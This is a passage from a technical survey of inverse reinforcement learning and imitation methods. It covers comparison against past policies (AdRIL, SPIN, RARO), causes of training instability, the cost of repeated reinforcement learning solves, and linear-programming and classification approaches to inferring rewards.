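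Their practical method, AdRIL, keeps the trajectories from all earlier rounds. After k rounds, the simplest version gives a reward of 1 at each point in the expert's data, a penalty proportional to 1/k along earlier trajectories, and 0 everywhere else. The learner then maximises this reward plus entropy. On simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task, AdRIL outperformed GAIL in every environment tested. This supports the approach as a whole, but AdRIL also computes its reward differently from GAIL, so the comparison does not show how much the old trajectories contributed.

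### Inferring constraints against a growing set

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) shows that a comparison set that grows every round can still be used with neural networks. It addresses a related problem, in which the analyst knows the reward but not a constraint that the expert also respects, such as using no more than 3 units of energy on average. The constraint is that the expected discounted sum of an unknown function c(s, a) must not exceed a threshold β.

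Their ideal procedure starts with an empty set of policies and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its total of c at or below β, and add it to the set.
2. Choose c to make the smallest total in the set as large as possible, while keeping the expert's total at or below β.

Step 2 has the same worst-case form as the max-margin algorithm. Suppose the known reward in the four-policy example is the first feature, progress along the road, and the expert picks E. Without a constraint, A is the best policy. Step 2 then raises A's total above β and keeps E's below it. E is the best remaining policy, so the loop has found the expert's policy.

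The general proof starts from the fact that the expert's policy always satisfies the current constraint, so each new policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's. Gaurav and colleagues assume that no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward, so the new policy either is the expert's or earns more. If every policy in the set earns more, a constraint function proportional to the reward excludes them all and still permits the expert's. The loop can therefore keep excluding policies until it reaches the expert's.

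The proof also assumes a finite number of policies, and in the worst case the loop ends only after adding all of them. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the set can become very large before the procedure converges. They also want to avoid the difficult optimisation in step 2. Their practical version keeps the policies but replaces the smallest total with the average total of a mixture.

This removes the guarantee. Suppose β is 1 and two policies in the set have totals of 9 and 0.5. Their average is 4.75, well above the threshold, although the second policy satisfies the constraint. Ng and Russell's sum over policies had the same weakness.

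An even mixture also causes a problem as the learner improves. Later policies behave partly like the expert, so training pushes c up on the same state-action pairs where c has to stay low for the expert. Gaurav and colleagues therefore give more weight to unusual behaviour. They train a density model, which estimates how probable each state-action pair is under the expert, and use it to calculate the negative log-probability of the expert's pairs. A learner's pair counts as unusual if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the expert's mean. A trajectory's weight is the share of its pairs that are unusual.

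The method draws policies from the set with probabilities proportional to the average weight of their trajectories, then weights each drawn trajectory again when it calculates the average total of c. If 80 per cent of the pairs in every trajectory are unusual for one policy and 40 per cent for another, the first policy therefore has four times the influence. The weighting keeps the expert's behaviour out of the comparison, but it also gives little weight to policies that differ from the expert's in only a few places, and in the four-policy example the closest rivals were the ones that narrowed down the reward.

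The experiments compared the method with a version of GAIL adapted to constraints and with ICRL, an earlier maximum-entropy method. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the true and learned constraint functions, and behaviour mismatch measures how much the learner's state-action visits differ from the expert's. Both are averages over five runs, and lower is better.

| Environment | Constraint error: GAIL | ICRL | Gaurav and colleagues | Behaviour mismatch: GAIL | ICRL | Gaurav and colleagues |
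|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Gridworld B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

The growing set gave the lowest constraint error on every task, but the results for behaviour are less clear. On Gridworld B and the first CartPole task, its lead over GAIL is small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, ICRL matched the expert better despite learning a much less accurate constraint. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to their method finding a worse policy for its learned constraint, so a better constrained reinforcement learning solver might close the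 gap.

The method also inferred from recordings of highway driving that cars should stay about 3 to 4 seconds behind the car in front. This is plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint.

### Language models and their own responses

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, a demonstration is a response written by an expert, and the alternatives are all the other responses the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to enumerate, so the comparison uses responses generated by the current model or an earlier one. Storing an old model's responses as text takes far less space than storing the model.

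An early method of this kind is SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned on human responses. In each iteration, the previous model answers the prompts in the dataset, and the method looks for a function f(x, y) that scores the human response y to prompt x above the generated response y′. The loss for each pair is

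log(1 + exp(−(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)))).

The new model then maximises f, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous model. With penalty strength λ, the ideal new model multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(f(x, y)/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio of new to old probabilities therefore determines f, up to a constant for each prompt, so SPIN can train the new model without a separate reward network.

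As defined, SPIN takes its comparison responses from the previous model, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move in each iteration. Chen and colleagues prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as human responses. This result identifies where the process should stop but does not bound the number of iterations.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral-7B and 50,000 prompts from its original fine-tuning data. The model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data either didn't improve the scores or lowered them. The gains must therefore have come from comparing the human responses with the model's own.

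More recent methods use reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. *rePIRL*, for instance, draws its comparisons from the policy it is training. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, keep old responses as well as new ones. Their method, RARO, trains one model as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic is given the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and must identify the expert's or declare a tie.

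The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakenly picks the policy's answer. Both earn less for a tie. On mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues tried tie rewards between 0.52 and 0.60 for the critic. A critic that cannot tell two equally good answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie, which also gives the policy a steadier reward.

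RARO stores every past answer from the policy, together with the expert's answer to the same question. Half of the critic's training pairs come from this store, and the other half from the current batch. The policy learns only from the critic's judgement of its new answers.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of the model's poems that won.

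| Task and model size | Original model | Best baseline without a verifier | Iterative DPO | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 34.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 36.9 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.8 | – |
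| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct) on Countdown, but remained 7 to 10 percentage points behind on DeepMath. The poetry results depend on a single AI judge.

Iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the baseline most like SPIN. In each of three rounds, it samples one new response per question and trains the model to prefer the expert's response. On DeepMath, it left the two larger models worse than they started. Fine-tuning on the expert's answers, which comes before the first round, had already slightly lowered both models' scores, so forgetting old responses is not the obvious explanation.

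The trained critic is still useful for ranking answers. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic selected one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. A GAIL discriminator would lose this ability if the learner matched the expert perfectly, but here the policy was still far from matching the expert. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic's rankings may change greatly during training, so they are not a stable measure of answer quality.

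### Is forgetting the cause?

Rewards or policies may swing back and forth during training because the method no longer compares against old policies, but noisy gradients or a poor optimiser can produce similar curves. The best way to separate these causes is an experiment that changes only which policies the comparison includes.

Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on two gridworlds and two CartPole tasks, comparing it with a version that used only the newest policy and another that kept all policies with equal weights. On Gridworld A, the version with only the newest policy tended to diverge or cycle, but on the easier CartPole task all three versions converged quickly to similar results. Their method's weighting sped up convergence on two tasks, though they describe its overall benefit as minor.

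Cai and colleagues removed the store of old answers from RARO and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, the largest drop from removing any single component. They report that the policy learned to rotate through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, as one would expect if the critic forgot each trick once the policy stopped using it. The reported standard deviation of about 1.9 points for each score comes from resampling the test questions. It excludes variation between training runs, so it understates the uncertainty in the size of the effect.

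Other experiments show that training can be unstable even when old policies are kept. Gaurav and colleagues kept the mixture but changed how they enforced the limit, β, on the expert's total of c. Their usual method adds a fixed penalty when the total exceeds β, while the alternative uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the size of the penalty during training. On Gridworld A, the multiplier oscillated, and the share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint rose and then fell. The old policies were still in the comparison, so the optimiser must have caused the instability.

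The imitation method SQIL uses a fixed reward, so it cannot forget an old policy by refitting the reward to a new one. Its performance still collapsed on the tasks Swamy and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the reward not adjusting as the learner's behaviour changes.

In RARO, using a critic that judged each answer without seeing the expert's reduced accuracy to 36.9 per cent, even when the old answers were kept. Cai and colleagues explain that as the policy approaches the expert, such a critic can only guess, which makes the policy's reward noisy. Removing the tie option reduced accuracy to 38.6 per cent.

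The full version of RARO was stable on Countdown and DeepMath, but on poetry the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, even though the critic kept training on old poems. The policy's score on held-out prompts also oscillated while rising overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image generation, where a powerful discriminator can rely on temporary quirks of the generator. They also suggest that several styles of poem may be equally good, in which case some of the oscillation may come from the task rather than a fault in the training.

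## How well must each reinforcement learning problem be solved?

Each new reward estimate poses a new reinforcement learning problem, and the analyst has to decide how much effort to spend on it before changing the reward again. For imitation, the learner only needs to do about as well as the expert under each estimate. Checking whether a reward is right takes more effort, because the violation test requires a nearly optimal policy.

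### What repeated solves cost

The total computation is roughly the number of reward estimates times the computation needed to solve one reinforcement learning problem. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) trained the experts for ten simulated control tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, using 1 million environment steps per task. If each of Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds took that many steps, the loop would need 30 million. One run of Jain and colleagues' imitation method, also 1 million steps, took about 2.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 30 million steps would take about three days.

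Each reinforcement learning problem takes more computation to solve when the policy is a language model. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) searches for rewards that produce good models. It doesn't use an expert, but its computation has the same nested structure. Each step of the search proposes eight rewards and trains a separate policy on each. A search of 5 to 16 steps therefore takes 40 to 128 training runs, plus the run that trains the final policy. Proposing four rewards per step instead of eight halved the computation without reducing performance on a set of school mathematics problems.

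### Reusing the policy in Bayesian methods

Successive reward estimates are often close together, so the old policy is a good place to start looking for the new one. Bayesian IRL depends heavily on this because it estimates a whole probability distribution over rewards. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an expert who chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

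exp(αQ*(s, a)).

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally, and α is the analyst's confidence in the expert. Combining the probabilities of the expert's actions with a prior distribution over rewards gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir estimate its mean from a random walk through possible rewards. Computing Q* for each reward on the walk requires finding the optimal policy for that reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the plain method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times.

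Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps the current policy and does the following at each step:

1. Propose a neighbouring reward on a grid.
2. Calculate the current policy's value for every state and action under the proposed reward.
3. If some action beats the policy's own choice in any state, restart policy iteration from the current policy. Otherwise, keep the policy, because it is still optimal.
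4. Accept or reject the proposal according to its posterior probability relative to the current reward.

In the four-policy example, a step from weights (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.5) leaves E optimal, so PolicyWalk does no new planning. A step from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.65, 0.4) crosses the edge of the feasible range. A now scores 0.65 and E scores 0.63, so the policy has to change. In a larger problem, the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few steps of policy iteration find it.

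An analyst who wants a policy at the end needs to solve only one more reinforcement learning problem, using the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for that reward minimizes expected loss.

They also prove that with N states and a uniform prior, the walk takes on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to get within ε of the posterior, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks like 1/N. This condition is restrictive because it lets the demonstrations make one reward likelier than another by at most a constant factor, and the number of steps grows with at least the square of that factor. The proof also ignores the normalizing sum in each state's action probabilities, even though this sum changes with the reward.

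On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. These tests did not measure the computation saved by reusing policies. Bajgar and colleagues avoid most of the planning by sampling Q* values and computing the rewards from them, which is much easier than planning. They report that this scales better than PolicyWalk.

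### One policy update for each reward update

A learner can also change the reward before the policy has caught up. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that a single policy update per round can be enough. Their method, ML-IRL, repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the current policy's soft values Q(s, a) under the current reward. A soft value counts future entropy as well as future reward.
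2. Give each action a new probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. Sample one trajectory from the new policy and one from the expert, and move the reward parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the expert's reward relative to the learner's.

With a linear reward, step 3 adds a multiple of the expert's discounted features minus the learner's. This is the maximum-entropy gradient, computed with the current policy instead of the optimal one.

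The substitution works because the policy's errors fade while the reward changes slowly. Let e_k be the largest gap in round k between the current policy's soft values and the optimal ones for the same reward. The proof shows that

e_k ≤ γe_{k−1} + 2L · (change in the reward parameters),

where L limits how fast the optimal soft values change with the parameters. If the parameters never move by more than Δ in a round, the error eventually settles at or below 2LΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 200LΔ, and an initial error takes up to about 69 rounds to halve. Starting again from a random policy in every round would throw this progress away.

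The reward steps therefore have to be small, but very small steps slow the search for a reward. Zeng and colleagues balance the two by making the step size proportional to 1/√K, where K is the planned number of rounds. The average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both fall in proportion to 1/√K, so halving either one takes about four times as many rounds. Halving the gradient itself takes about 16 times as many.

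The guarantee has three main conditions:

- Under every policy, the distribution over states approaches its long-run form at a geometric rate.
- The reward's gradient with respect to its parameters is bounded and changes smoothly.
- The soft values in step 1 are exact.

The method then approaches a point where the gradient is zero. For a linear reward this is the best fit, but for a neural network it may be a poor one.

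*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that exact soft values are rarely available. The practical version of ML-IRL estimates them with a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the guarantee does not cover these estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence with approximate values for very wide two-layer networks. In one version, each round makes one more value update than the last, so 1,000 rounds take about 500,000 updates. Another version makes a single update per round, but the proven bound on the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 256. These results concern reaching the best possible reward parameters and not just a zero gradient, so their rates are not directly comparable with the 2022 ones.

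Alternating updates can still be slow. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ML-IRL took about 510 seconds per reward update on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and 54 seconds on a linear control problem. At the CartPole speed, a day allows about 170 reward updates. Methods with a more elaborate reward update took between about 1,000 and 1,460 seconds per update on the two problems.

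### The learner only has to match the expert

Warm starts don't help much if the learner has never found the states where the reward is. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) final outcomes earns a reward. The learner may have to try nearly all of them to find the best response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, the number of environment interactions standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the length of the task.

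Much of this search is unnecessary for imitation. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner only has to compete with the expert, on average, under the rewards that come up during training. For a task of T steps, the mixture of all the learner's policies satisfies

loss under the true reward ≤ average shortfall + T × average reward regret.

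The shortfall is how much lower each policy's return is than the expert's under that round's reward. Reward regret, measured per step of the task, goes to zero if the analyst chooses rewards by a no-regret rule, as in MWAL. Unlike MWAL's guarantee, the bound does not involve the optimal policy for each reward estimate.

### Starting in states the expert visited

Swamy and colleagues use the demonstrations to shorten the search. One of their algorithms works backwards through the task. It starts the learner in states that the expert reached just before the last step, chooses a policy for that step, and holds it fixed while choosing a policy for the step before. In the 20-step example, if the expert reaches the rewarded outcome, the learner can try both actions at each of the expert's 20 states, which takes about 40 attempts, compared with up to a million for a blind search.

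The general guarantee requires more interactions. With |A| actions, T steps and an allowed error of ε per stage, the number grows like T⁴|A|²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, this comes to 64 million, which is more than the number of possible outcomes. For 50 steps it comes to 2.5 billion, compared with about 10¹⁵ outcomes. The advantage over enumerating outcomes therefore appears only in longer tasks.

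Training in the expert's states lets errors compound, because an early mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went. Over T steps, an average training error of ε̄ can produce a loss on the order of ε̄T², and a matching lower bound shows that the loss can grow this fast. Standard IRL trains in the learner's own states, and its loss grows only in proportion to T. With a training error of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the two bounds are 1,000 and 1, although the training error is measured on different states in each case. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a perfect policy earns at most 1,000 over those steps, so a loss of 1,000 could cancel all of it.

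Behavioural cloning has the same worst case without any environment interaction, but it gives the learner no way to tell which mistakes matter. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows, where only the top two earn a reward and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes moves down by mistake. If the first step is cloned from the expert, the learner goes straight, and the mistake then takes it out of the rewarded rows. The backward method runs the later policy while training the first step, so the learner discovers this risk and moves up first.

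Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, starts from an expert state with probability α and otherwise lets the learner reach its own states. Its loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds. They could prove little more about the method, because a low training error on the mixture of starting states does not guarantee a low error on either kind of state alone.

FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations and ten runs per method. On walking and running tasks, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, which always starts from expert states. But α = 1 worked best in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Ren and colleagues later noted that FILTER's strongest AntMaze results had also used expert data to train the policy. When they tested FILTER without that data, it scored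 zero.

Resetting a learner to an arbitrary state is easy in most simulators, but a real car usually cannot be put back into the middle of an expert's manoeuvre.

### Training on the expert's data

Ren and colleagues avoid resets by training the learner on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's. Their first method, HyPE, uses both kinds of data to estimate the value of each action, so the learner can find out that the expert's states are valuable without first reaching them by chance. For a task of length T, with M policy updates per reward, the average shortfall is at most of order T²/√M, under strong assumptions about the environment and the value estimates. Doubling the length of the task therefore requires 16 times as many updates to keep the same bound.

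The second method, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the mixed data and resets the learner to expert states inside that model. It needs much less real interaction, but errors in the model, again multiplied by T², add to the loss.

On simulated locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than the alternatives. HyPER used 150,000 environment steps, while HyPE and the other model-free methods used 1 million. Their lead was larger on the harder tasks. In AntMaze, none of the earlier interactive methods earned any reward. HyPE earned some but fell short of behavioural cloning unless it used resets. HyPER outperformed cloning without using real resets, and it needed about a tenth as much interaction as HyPE with resets to match cloning.

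Simply adding expert data to the learner's stored experience also helps. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learners trained this way reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four tasks after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps each, or 0.7 to 1.5 million steps in total. The same method without the expert data was significantly slower. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of an expert state, because the learner's own choice may still be poor.

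### What a weak solver damages

A weak solver can hurt the final policy, but how much depends on the imitation method. Jain and colleagues ran several imitation methods with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, TD7 and the older, weaker TD3. The adversarial methods did considerably worse overall with TD3, although their scores on the cheetah and walker tasks were similar with either algorithm. Jain and colleagues' own method, successor feature matching (SFM), performed almost as well with TD3 as with TD7.

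SFM replaces the alternating game with a single reinforcement learning run. It uses successor features, which are running estimates of the discounted features that will follow each state and action. At every step, SFM sets the reward weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, and moves the policy slightly to reduce the difference. The same reward made the learner jump between A and B when it switched to a full best response each time. Suppose the expert again chooses A and B equally often, and the learner starts by choosing A 90 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the learner settles at an even split.

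SFM had an average score 16 per cent higher than its competitors' across the ten tasks, using a single demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions. It still has to explore, and it produces no lasting reward estimate, so the comparison of TD3 with TD7 provides evidence only about policies.

Finding a policy that scores as well as the expert is not enough to test a recovered reward. The solver that missed B and returned E under the false weights (0, 1) would have met the requirement of Ren and colleagues' theorem. Expert resets and expert data make such misses more likely because they steer the search towards the expert's behaviour and away from very different policies that might score higher. An analyst who wants the reward should therefore follow fast training with a separate, wide search for a policy that scores higher than the expert under that reward.

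Zeng and colleagues tested both the policy and the reward that ML-IRL learns. With one expert trajectory, the better of its two versions scored between 84 and 101 per cent of the expert's score on five simulated robot tasks. They also learned a reward from one four-legged robot and used it to train another with disabled legs. The second robot scored 188, compared with 320 when it trained on the true reward and between −1 and 156 when it trained on rewards from the three other methods they tested. But they did not repeat the test with each policy fully optimised, so the shortfall from 320 may come from the single demonstration or the change of robot as much as from optimising each policy only partly.

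*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems, varied the effort by sampling 4, 8 or 16 answers per question, and measured both outputs.

| Answers per question | Problems solved at the first attempt | Reward's ability to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
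| 4 | 53% | 89% |
| 8 | 58% | 83% |
| 16 | 57% | 86% |

An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than chance. Increasing the number of answers per question from 4 to 8 improved the policy but made the reward less accurate, and increasing it to 16 changed the policy very little. More answers make each policy update less noisy but don't necessarily bring the policy closer to the optimum for the current reward, so the test is only indirect evidence about how completely each problem must be solved.

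## When can the comparison be made without generating policies?

The methods described so far run reinforcement learning to find policies that might beat the expert. This search is unnecessary if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state, because checking single actions is then enough. Other methods avoid the search with less information, but each relies on an extra assumption about the expert, the reward or the data.

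### Changing one action at a time

The first two algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* cover this case. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and number the actions in each state so that the expert's is always a₁. Let P_a be the matrix whose row s lists the chance of each next state after action a in state s, and let R be the list of rewards. The expert's values, one for each starting state, satisfy

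V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.

Now let the agent take a different action a once and then return to the expert's policy. This is worth R + γP_aV. The reward R appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the change never helps if P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

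As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell proved that the expert's policy is optimal if and only if this condition holds. A 2024 Brown University lecture also writes the condition with the expert's transition matrix instead of P_a₁, which avoids renumbering the actions.

If a change helps once, a policy that makes it on every visit to that state beats the expert's policy. Conversely, suppose that no single change helps, and let π be any policy. Following π for one step and then the expert's policy is worth at most V from every state. Following π for two steps and then the expert's policy is worth no more than following π for one, because what comes after the first step is itself worth at most V. The same argument works for any number of steps. As the number grows, the expert's part of the value shrinks toward zero because of discounting, so π alone is worth at most V.

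A reward estimate fails this test even if improving on the expert's policy takes two changes at once. Suppose the estimate gives 0 for the main road, −1 for a side street and 10 for a car park beyond it, and the expert's policy would turn back from the side street. Turning off the main road once is worth −1, so that change alone does not improve the policy. But in the side street, driving on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, so the estimate violates the inequality for that state. The condition requires the expert's action in every state because, if the expert never enters the side street, recordings do not show what the expert would do there, and the analyst cannot write that inequality.

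A 5×5 grid with four actions has three other actions in each of 25 states, so it needs 75 inequalities, while a list of all policies would need about 10¹⁵. The 128×128 grid needs 49,152. The matrices multiplying R do not depend on the reward, so the analyst computes them once and never solves a reinforcement learning problem. Brown and Niekum's shortcut of changing one action at a time relies on the same principle.

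Small violations of the condition can add up, as with Kamoutsi and colleagues' tolerance. If a single change can gain up to η, a policy that makes such changes at every step can gain up to η/(1 − γ).

The zero reward still passes, so Ng and Russell use a linear program to choose among the remaining rewards. It maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, minus a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Unlike the margin in Abbeel and Ng's loop, this gap need not fall to zero, because the comparison leaves out the expert's own action.

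### One variable for each state and action

Syed, Bowling and Schapire avoid listing policies by describing each one through its occupancy measure. Write x(s, a) for the policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair, and α(s) for the chance of starting in s. Every occupancy measure satisfies the Bellman flow constraints:

the sum over a of x(s, a) = α(s) + γ × the sum over s′ and a′ of x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′), for every state s,

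and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals from other visits. The 5×5 grid has 100 variables and 25 of these equations.

Any solution x also gives a policy. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability

x(s, a) / (the sum over a′ of x(s, a′)).

If the policy never visits s, it can be assigned any action there. Syed, Bowling and Schapire prove that the occupancy measure of this policy is exactly x. The solutions therefore form a polytope, a region with flat sides, that consists of exactly the policies' occupancy measures. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, but the constraints describe the region without listing those policies.

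Feature expectations are weighted sums of the x's, so the game that MWAL plays over many rounds becomes a single linear program, called LPAL. It maximises a number B subject to the flow constraints and

B ≤ (the sum over s and a of φᵢ(s, a)x(s, a)) − μ_E(i), for every feature i.

B is the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature. Because the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the learner's value exceeds the expert's by at least B. In the four-policy example, LPAL picks E even if the expert achieves only (0.4, 0.4), as MWAL did.

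The program's solver returns a policy and a multiplier for each feature inequality. These multipliers are optimal weights for the other player in the game, and the learned policy is a best response to them. In the example, the multipliers could be any weights in the feasible range, so they don't identify the true reward.

An analyst can also use occupancy measures to turn a mixed policy into a stationary one, by averaging the occupancy measures of its members and applying the formula above. The stationary policy has the same value as the mixture under every reward. Suppose a mixture draws two policies with equal probability, and they take different actions in a certain state. If the first policy visits that state ten times as often as the second, the stationary policy takes the first policy's action there with probability 10/11.

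In the gridworld tests, each method received the exact feature expectations of an optimal expert. The table shows the average time in seconds, over 10 trials, that each method took to find a policy with at least 95 per cent of the expert's value.

| Grid | Features | MWAL with value iteration | MWAL with policy iteration | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.43 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406.24 | 307.58 | 80.21 |
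| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.93 | 1,469.56 | 588.60 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.37 | 35.33 | 8.62 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.71 | 1,402.10 | 11.14 |

LPAL's speed advantage depends mainly on the number of features. With 64 features, it was about 2.5 to 7 times faster than MWAL with policy iteration, and with 2,304 it was more than 100 times faster. LPAL is faster because it solves only one linear program. A version of MWAL that solved a linear program over occupancy measures in every round took almost 30,000 seconds on the largest grid.

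### Classifying the expert's actions

A linear program with one variable per state-action pair is impossible for a robot arm with 10¹⁴ states, and it needs transition probabilities that the analyst may not know. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, start from a classifier instead. Their method, RCAL, learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state. For every recorded state, the classifier's loss is

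max over a of [q(s, a) + l(s, a)] − q(s, the expert's action),

where l is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. Maximum margin planning uses a loss in the same way, but there the maximum runs over whole policies and requires a planner. Here it runs over a few actions in one state.

An ordinary classifier ignores where actions lead. RCAL brings this in through the reward that the scores imply:

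R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over next states, of the highest score there).

Under this reward, q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally. If the expert's action has the highest score in every state, the expert is therefore optimal for the implied reward. Any perfect classifier comes with such a reward, though it may be an implausibly complicated one. Piot and colleagues assume that the true reward is zero almost everywhere, so they penalise the average size of

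q(s, a) − γ × (the highest score in the next state)

over recorded transitions.

When outcomes are random, this penalty can be positive even if the implied reward is zero. Suppose an action with a score of 1 leads with equal probability to a state whose highest score is 0 or one whose highest score is 2. Ignoring discounting, the implied reward is zero, but every recorded transition adds 1 to the penalty. RCAL also isn't guaranteed to find the best scores, because the penalty makes the training problem non-convex.

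The tests used a highway simulator and 100 randomly generated MDPs. With only the expert's transitions, RCAL did better than two IRL methods and slightly better than ordinary classification. The IRL methods did badly because the algorithm that turned their rewards into policies often failed to converge. In the highway simulator, adding 100 random trajectories of 10 steps each brought the IRL method SCIRL level with RCAL, while ordinary classification fell well behind. Random trajectories include actions the expert would avoid, so they provide data on which states those actions lead to.

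Both sets of problems had sparse rewards, as RCAL assumes. Piot and colleagues measured only the learned policies, so the tests do not show whether the implied rewards were accurate.

### Looking only at nearby paths

For continuous problems, Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, compare each demonstration only with small variations on it. They start from the maximum-entropy model and approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function of the actions. The partition function then has a closed form, so the method needs neither a planner nor samples. The approximate log-probability of the demonstration is

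½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π.

Here g is the slope of the total reward as the actions change, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, |−H| is the determinant of −H, and d is the number of action values along the path. The formula favours rewards that put the demonstration near the top of a steep peak.

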